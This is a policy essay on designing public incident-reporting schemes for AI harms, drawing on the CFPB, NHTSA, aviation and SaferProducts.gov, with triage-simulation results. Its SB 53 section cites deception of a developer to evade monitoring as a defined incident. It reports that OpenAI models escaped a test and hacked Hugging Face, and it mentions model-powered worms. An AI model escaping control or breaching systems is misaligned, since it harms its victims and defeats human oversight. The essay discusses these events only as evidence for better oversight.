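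Each report in a formal scheme has to concern an identified system, because complaints about "AI" in general don't show which system needs repair. The organisers should also decide beforehand what pattern will trigger action. Otherwise they could search thousands of combinations of product and harm until something looked alarming.

Repeated checking is also a problem, because staff who run an ordinary significance test every morning will eventually get a positive result by chance alone. Dai and others have developed a method for finding groups that a system harms more than others, such as black applicants for a bank's loans. It uses a sequential test, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often staff check the data.

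The method still depends on an assumption about how much groups differ in their willingness to report. If one group is three times as likely to complain about the same treatment, it will appear to suffer three times the harm. Organisers can check a sample of reports or look for outside data on who reports, but both take work.

Somebody must also be able to act on the result. A developer can examine its own logs and withdraw a model, but it can also ignore an embarrassing finding. An outside body is more independent but knows little beyond what the reports contain. Dai and colleagues accept that biased or coordinated reports might make the data unusable, and say that only a real trial can show whether they would. Their proposal answers the third premise in principle, because it makes verifying every report unnecessary, but they haven't yet shown that the result would be reliable for AI.

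### What to ask on the form

Better forms could fill some of the gaps. The OECD's framework has 29 criteria, seven of them compulsory. Its questions go well beyond what most users know. For example, reporters are asked whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. FLARE-AI requires only six answers but covers 22 kinds of information by Longpre and colleagues' count, compared with 21 for the OECD's framework.

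In the 2026 template from Sidhu and colleagues, reporters mark dates, the number of people affected and the economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. This is a good idea, because staff can ask the company about whatever is marked "unknown", while a guess may mislead them.

But the template does not offer the same choice for the model's version, which is compulsory. Reporters must give at least 16 answers in all, including their names and a suggestion of what contributed to the incident. A developer could do this easily, but a parent whose child has been talking to a chatbot would probably have to invent a version number or give up. Invented version numbers would especially damage the kind of analysis described above, because analysts would attribute harm to the wrong product.

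Security researchers found that early versions of FLARE-AI lacked "unknown" options, which Longpre and colleagues then added. Lay reporters certainly need these options if experts do.

A form for the public should therefore ask for things people can look up: the app, the date and time, what happened, and whether they still have the conversation. It could also ask for permission to obtain the logs from the company. Staff can seek the remaining details later, and only for reports that matter. Many reports would be incomplete, but that is acceptable if the alternative is fewer reports or false precision. No one has yet measured how well lay reporters can fill in any of the three forms, so the number who would give up is unknown. A complete report can also be false, because a person using a chatbot can fill in 29 fields as easily as six.

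### Confidential reports and public ones

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a model of confidential reporting, on behalf of the US aviation regulator. According to Gailmard, Spence and colleagues in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, the system shields people who report from civil liability and from some of the regulator's penalties, including suspension of a pilot's certificate. The public can read only anonymised reports. FAERS and VAERS, by contrast, give the public access to their data.

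The aviation system has to reassure pilots about penalties because they are often reporting their own mistakes. AI companies' employees may need similar reassurance. Most users don't risk losing a licence, but they may have to hand over a conversation about their health, their marriage or a crime. They mainly need a promise of privacy, and immunity from penalties would add little.

Confidentiality also protects companies from allegations that nobody has checked. The CFPB gave this as one reason for its decision to stop publishing complaint narratives, which consumers write in their own words. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives* (2026) dates the decision to 14 August. The Bureau now argues that narratives are one-sided and unrepresentative, that they mislead consumers and needlessly damage companies' reputations, and that it cannot, "as a practical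 matter", verify them.

JD Supra's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026) reports that the lenders' trade association, AFSA, had already asked the Bureau to stop publication, arguing that no law requires it and that it can significantly harm creditors without a corresponding benefit to consumers.

The Bureau will still collect complaints and share them with other regulators, and it is moving the old narratives to an online archive. The public database keeps 15 fields for each complaint, including the company, the product and the type of problem, according to *CFPB Pulls 3M Complaint Narratives*, a newsletter from the business data vendor Cobalt Intelligence.

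The public loses the detail. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, reports that narratives helped ProPublica reporters with several investigations. In one narrative, a borrower accused a tribal loan company of loansharking. Consumer groups quoted in NCLC's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* argue that discrimination will become harder to prove and that companies will have less reason to fix problems. Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, also opposes the change.

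Some defenders of the narratives overstate how much the Bureau checked them. Protect Borrowers' *Trump CFPB Buries Financial Companies Abuses* quotes the claim that the Bureau confirmed each person was a real customer before publishing their complaint. But according to Cobalt Intelligence, a complaint could also appear after 15 days if the company had not replied. Confirming that someone is a customer also doesn't show that their complaint is accurate.

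The Bureau's decision, though, removes the text and keeps the counts, which copying distorts most. McKenna needed the public text to show that more than half of the narratives published for 2025 were copies. For new complaints, outsiders will see a company's total rise but won't be able to tell whether it reflects a thousand separate grievances or one letter sent a thousand times.

Secrecy is also a weak defence against the misuse of reports. It might have prevented Miller's paper, which relied on public data, but Prasad was an official and would have had access to the reports anyway. Both made the mistake of drawing a conclusion about cause that the reports couldn't support.

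An AI authority could publish some of what it receives and withhold the rest. It could keep conversations and names confidential, group duplicate reports, and publish both the number of reports and the number of distinct accounts behind them. It could add short extracts, with the reporter's consent, and the company's reply. This would take staff time. California has avoided that work by keeping its reports confidential, and Texas has avoided it by leaving its complaints open to the public without assessing them.

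## Limited staff, severity thresholds and sending reports to the developer first

A backlog grows for as long as reports arrive faster than staff can examine them. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates an AI regulator in this position. In the simulation, the regulator receives an average of 25 reports a month from the "community" of ordinary users, 12 from crowdsourced exercises such as public hacking contests, and five from experts.

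Each report takes up some units of staff effort. The simulation draws this cost from a log-normal distribution, in which most reports are cheap and a few are very expensive. The mean of such a distribution is exp(μ + σ²/2), so the paper's settings for μ and σ imply these workloads:

| Source | Reports a month | Mean cost | Monthly load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 25 | 5.1 | 127 |
| Crowdsourced | 12 | 8.8 | 106 |
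| Expert | 5 | 25.7 | 128 |
| All | 42 | 8.6 | 361 |

The regulator can handle half the average load, or about 181 units a month. The other half, roughly 21 reports a month, joins the backlog. After a year the backlog equals six months of reports, and staff would need another year to clear it even if no new reports came in.

Community reports make up 60% of all reports but only about 35% of the work. If the regulator refused them all and kept the same staff, the load would fall to about 234 units, still more than the 181 the staff can handle. The backlog would keep growing, but 70% more slowly. These numbers come from settings that the researchers chose to resemble earlier studies, and nobody has measured the real workload of such an office.

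### Choosing which reports to examine

Cebrian and colleagues compared four triage policies, with 100 runs of each. Under two of them, staff ignore severity and take reports either in order of arrival or at random. Under priority-based triage, staff start with the highest-scoring reports. The score is ln(1 + *a* × *d*), where *a* is how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem, from 0 to 1, and *d* is the potential damage. The fourth policy uses the same score but also favours a spread of different risks.

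| Policy | Mean potential damage of processed reports | Mean cost | Reports a month that 181 units would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 22 |
| Priority-based | 559 | 11.2 | 16 |
| Priority with a spread of risks | 458 | 9.7 | 19 |

The last column is calculated from the mean costs. Under priority-based triage, staff handle reports with higher costs, so they get through about a quarter fewer than under first come, first served. They still deal with about 2.4 times as much potential damage a month. Requiring a spread of risks reduces that gain only slightly.

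No policy shrinks the total workload. Triage decides which reports wait, and under strict priority a low-scoring report may wait forever.

The researchers then let each group's reporting rate change with how staff handled its reports. If staff process a smaller share of a group's reports than the group expects, it sends fewer the next month, though never less than half its original rate. If staff process a larger share, it sends more. Under priority-based triage, experts therefore report more over time, while the community and crowdsourced groups report less. Security problems decline because staff act on them, but problems that only ordinary users report, such as failures of content moderation, return.

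The worry is plausible, but the researchers built the effect into the model and did not observe it in real people. A regulator could limit the effect by reserving some capacity for low-scoring reports. A quarter of the monthly capacity would cover about nine average community reports.

A more serious weakness is that the simulation's settings largely guarantee its result. The average expert report has at least ten times the potential damage of the average community report, ordinary users never report security flaws, and experts never report privacy violations or bias. Real users' reports may be better than this. In the UK's Yellow Card scheme, patients' reports of side effects were serious about as often as those from health professionals. The simulation also treats reports as independent of each other, so it has no equivalent of the copied letters that flooded the US consumer finance bureau.

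A test on real data only partly addresses these objections. Cebrian and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to estimate how damaging each of 152,296 ChatGPT conversations with toxic content was, but nobody had reported these conversations as incidents. The classifier would also give a low toxicity score to a chatbot that politely recommends a fatal dose.

### The car complaints that one person screened

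The fourth premise is that serious reports get lost among unexamined ones. This happened at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. In 2014 it received 78,000 consumer complaints, and one employee did the first screening, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (2015), which summarises an audit by the transport department's inspector general.

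According to the audit quoted in Consumerist's *Another Report Finds NHTSA Failed To Hold Automakers Responsible For Defects* (2015), NHTSA's screener decided "within a matter of seconds" whether a complaint deserved a second look, partly because other duties took up half the day. About 330 complaints arrived daily, so four hours of screening would allow about 44 seconds for each. The agency set aside about 90% of them. Other screeners were supposed to search for similar complaints, but half told the auditors they did not do so consistently, according to Automotive Fleet's *Audit Report Critical of Fed Safety Investigations*.

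Before NHTSA acted on a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars, it had received 9,266 complaints involving the models that GM eventually recalled. They may not all have concerned the switch, but three indicated a death. One driver correctly identified the part and explained that the slightest touch could turn the car off while it was moving.

The complaints were also of poor quality, as opponents of public reporting would expect. In 50% to 75% of them, consumers named the wrong part, and roughly a quarter had too little information to show whether there was a safety problem. But the agency gave consumers little guidance on what to include, according to the National Law Review, and it relied heavily on their complaints to decide what to pursue.

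Closing the public channel would not have solved the problem, because NHTSA also mishandled information from the manufacturer. GM had given the agency a state trooper's report suggesting that the switch might have caused the airbags to fail in a fatal 2007 crash, but the agency overlooked it. The auditors also found that staff did not follow standard statistical practice when analysing manufacturers' data.

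NHTSA's choice of cases made things worse. In testimony to the Senate, the DOT Office of Inspector General criticised the agency for concentrating on the problems most likely to end in a recall. An AI authority could make a similar mistake by preferring reports that are easy to prove. It would then favour experts with complete records over users with a screenshot, even if the users had suffered worse harm.

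Some of this would be easier to fix now, because a language model could read all 330 complaints in a day, group the similar ones and flag any that mention a death. Staff would still have to read a random sample of the complaints it set aside, because its screening could be unreliable too.

### Two positions in California

The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May lists two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up the state's AI incident reporting mechanism and a second channel for developers' confidential risk assessments. For comparison, the agenda lists three positions to help local governments plan the evacuation of pets, and it recommends approving both requests. The state's Department of Justice would get eight positions to implement SB 53.

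The legislature did not have the Cal OES figure when it estimated the bill's cost. In its March agenda, the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review attributes this to late amendments.

Two people who did nothing but read reports, at half an hour each, could read about 30 a day. That would be plenty at the rate the AI Incident Database adds records, fewer than 50 a month, but far too few at NHTSA's 330 a day. A few more salaries would be a small expense for a state, however, so a staff of two is weak evidence for the fifth premise, that no affordable design would work.

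### California's severity threshold

A high severity threshold could spare a small staff some of this work. Under SB 53, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury (the weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves);
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
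- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as in the whistleblower rules. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that actually cause harm. New York has since adopted California's definition.

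The definition applies to the public as well as to developers, and most of what ordinary users might report falls outside it. A sexual deepfake, for example, causes no bodily injury. A chatbot that encourages a suicide may have contributed to a death, but its developer has not obviously lost control of it.

The threshold saves less work than it appears to, because people will still send reports that fall below it. Many won't know the legal definition, and staff have to read a report to tell that it is out of scope. A threshold therefore reduces the number of investigations much more than the number of reports.

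### The Hugging Face breach

The threshold has already excluded one serious event. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, an event without deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage can qualify only if the model deceived its developer.

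Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it. Companies rarely request tougher rules after their own accidents, and this request suggests that the threshold is too high even for some of the companies it applies to.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, uses the Hugging Face breach to argue that developers should have to report near misses. It also proposes extending reporting to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases. The brief argues that a failure that happened to hurt nobody can have the same cause as one that kills people, so investigators can learn from it before anyone dies. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about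 the breach, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with each other.

GovAI also observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that the agents had breached. A breached company has no legal duty to report under SB 53 unless it is a frontier developer, so its report would count as a public one. The victim of an AI system may be a technically skilled company with its own logs, which is a good reason to keep a public channel open.

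The volume of near misses is a weaker objection to reporting them if the law separates what a developer must report from what an authority will accept. The law could require developers to report only defined kinds of near miss, such as an agent's escape from a test, while the authority accepts any report from the public and investigates very few of them.

Severity can also determine how quickly an incident is reported and reviewed. Sidhu and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. An authority could sort public reports in the same way, reviewing deaths first and putting minor complaints in a queue from which staff read only a sample. The less serious reports would still be available if someone wanted to look for a pattern.

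### Sending complaints to the company first

Having people report to the developer first would cut the number of reports more sharply. In 2026, the US consumer finance bureau responded to the surge in complaints by telling people to dispute errors with the credit reporting company first.

The industry has a reasonable case for this order. The company holds the record and can correct it, and US law normally gives it 30 days to investigate a dispute. If it fixes the error, the regulator doesn't need to get involved. The law also directs the Bureau to forward complaints from people who appear to have disputed the error already, which suggests Congress expected the dispute to come first.

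The National Consumer Law Center objects to such barriers. An extra step deters some people, and those who give up may be the ones with the least time or confidence, regardless of how strong their complaints are. It also does little to stop abuse, because a firm that sells copied letters can easily send one to the company, wait a month and then send another to the regulator.

Sending complaints to the company first also limits the regulator's data to disputes that the company failed to settle. The regulator may therefore never learn of a fault that the company quietly corrects for each person who complains.

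The case for requiring users to report to the developer first is weaker still for AI, because SB 53 gives users no right to have the developer investigate a complaint by any deadline. A user could wait indefinitely before being allowed to go to the authority.

SaferProducts.gov, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's public database, avoids this problem. Anyone harmed by a product such as a toaster or a cot can report the harm directly to the Commission, which keeps the report and, where practicable, sends the manufacturer a copy within five working days. It withholds the reporter's name unless they agree to share it. The manufacturer can comment or argue that the report is materially inaccurate, and the Commission normally publishes eligible reports 10 working days after sending them to the manufacturer.

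This gives the manufacturer an early chance to respond without letting it control whether the authority learns of the problem. An AI authority could forward reports in the same way without publishing them. Forwarding would be mostly automatic, as it already is at the consumer finance bureau, so an authority with limited staff could use this design instead of developer-first routing, which counts against the fifth premise.

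### What developers can and cannot see

The best argument for involving the developer early is that it has the logs and can withdraw a dangerous update the same day. Speed also matters for preserving evidence, because a company may delete logs under its normal retention policy. GovAI recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve. An authority that forwarded a report at once could attach an order to keep the relevant records, if the law gave it that power.

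A developer that receives reports first has a conflict of interest, because a confirmed incident can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a delayed product. It would be judging a complaint against itself with evidence that nobody else can see. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's new AI law gives some of those involved a reason to avoid reporting, and they call for strong standards to document and minimise conflicts of interest. Telling the developer first makes more sense for a security flaw that has not yet hurt anyone, because it gives the developer time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. The person who found the flaw still needs a date after which they can go to the authority.

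Developers also miss many incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The researchers attribute the gap partly to immature monitoring, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

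About 6.6% of people's reports in the AI services were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' alerts. But people's reports took longer to resolve, and staff had to pass 14.3% of them to a different team, compared with about 9% of the monitors' alerts.

This is useful evidence that a developer's own systems don't catch everything, but it is weak evidence about reports from the general public, because the study does not separate customers from Microsoft's engineers, who know the systems well. Most of the serious incidents studied in detail were slow services or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output from a model. Users often reported the bad output, which makes sense because a monitor can easily measure a delay but may not detect harmful advice.

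Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder still to monitor because the developer receives no logs. Matias and Zhang note that University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from device to device. A victim might not know which model powered the worm, and the model's developer could not look up what it had done. Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that build products on these models. But if someone runs a downloaded model privately, a developer-first rule may leave the victim with no company to notify.
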